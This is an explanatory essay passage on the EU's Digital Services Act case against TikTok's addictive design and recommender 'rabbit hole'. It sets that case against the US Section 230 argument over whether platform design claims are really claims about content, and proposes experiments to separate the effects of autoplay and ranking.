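The European Union has its own protections for platforms and free expression in place of Section 230 and the First Amendment. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. The European Commission can therefore act against a platform over its feed without proving that a particular child came to harm.

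The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. In February 2026 it said in a preliminary view that the app's addictive design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. On 6 November it also accused TikTok over the "rabbit hole" effect of its algorithm. *The EU Accuses TikTok's 'Rabbit Hole' Algorithm Of Breaching Its Content Rules* (Holt, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to change its For You feed to protect users' mental health.

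These are still accusations. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and TikTok could challenge that decision in court.

The November accusation depends more on content than the February one does. A regulator can see that a feed is endless without knowing what is in it, but can't identify a rabbit hole without classifying the videos, because a rabbit hole leads to narrower or more extreme material. The Act lets the Commission demand a platform's internal data, so it is better placed than an American jury to compare feeds with and without personalisation. The Commission would need such a comparison to separate the recommender's effect from the effect of the scrolling and autoplay it criticised in February.

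### A feed full of drying paint

Many defenders of Section 230 reject the distinction between design and content. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying, with the same endless scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications. He argues that nobody would become addicted or sue. He concludes that the features matter only because of the content they deliver, so a claim about design is really a claim about content. Reason's *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict* (2026) makes the same objection and calls such lawsuits attacks on speech.

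Masnick also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that a social media service consists of other people's posts and that its configuration is a publisher's decision about how to present them. Ranking search results, filtering spam and even putting the newest post first on a small forum are design choices that someone could blame for harm. Masnick argues that if claimants can avoid Section 230 by calling such choices design, the law will protect almost nothing.

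The paint example shows that a feed needs appealing content to hold anyone, but the features may still add viewing time. Suppose a teenager watches drying paint for one minute, whether autoplay is on or off. She watches comedy for 30 minutes with autoplay off and 40 minutes with it on. The extra ten minutes depend on both the comedy and autoplay. If autoplay adds a similar amount of time to football, cooking and chess videos, a court can find that it prolongs viewing without judging the content. The Netflix experiment made this kind of comparison by turning autoplay off without changing the catalogue.

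This reply works best when the alleged harm comes from time spent watching, such as a teenager losing sleep because videos of any kind keep her up. It works less well when the harm depends on what she saw. At a hearing on SB 976 in June, California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed. An hour of harmless videos would not have done that, so the example supports Masnick's argument better than the state's.

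Ranking is also harder to separate from content than autoplay is, because turning off personalised ranking changes which videos people see, while turning off autoplay leaves the same videos in the same order. When Meta gave some people a chronological feed in 2020, their use fell, but the mix of posts they saw changed too. A court therefore can't tell from the result how much of the fall came from losing accurate predictions and how much from losing the kinds of post that the system ranked highly.

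A claimant could still argue that the company is responsible for choosing a goal that rewards time spent, regardless of which posts achieve it. That argument comes close to Davila's reasoning, and it wouldn't apply to most of Masnick's examples, since a spam filter or a newest-first forum doesn't learn from each user how to keep them there. It wouldn't address his worry about small sites, which may not be able to afford a trial to prove that their design is harmless. Section 230 has been valuable to them partly because it can end a lawsuit early.

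The companies may already have better evidence on the ranking loop from their own long-running tests of chronological feeds, and claimants can demand internal records before a trial. The most useful test would randomly assign teenagers to four groups, one for each combination of personalised ranking on or off and autoplay on or off. Comparing the groups' use and sleep would give a court separate estimates of the two features' effects and show whether each effect is larger when the other feature is on.
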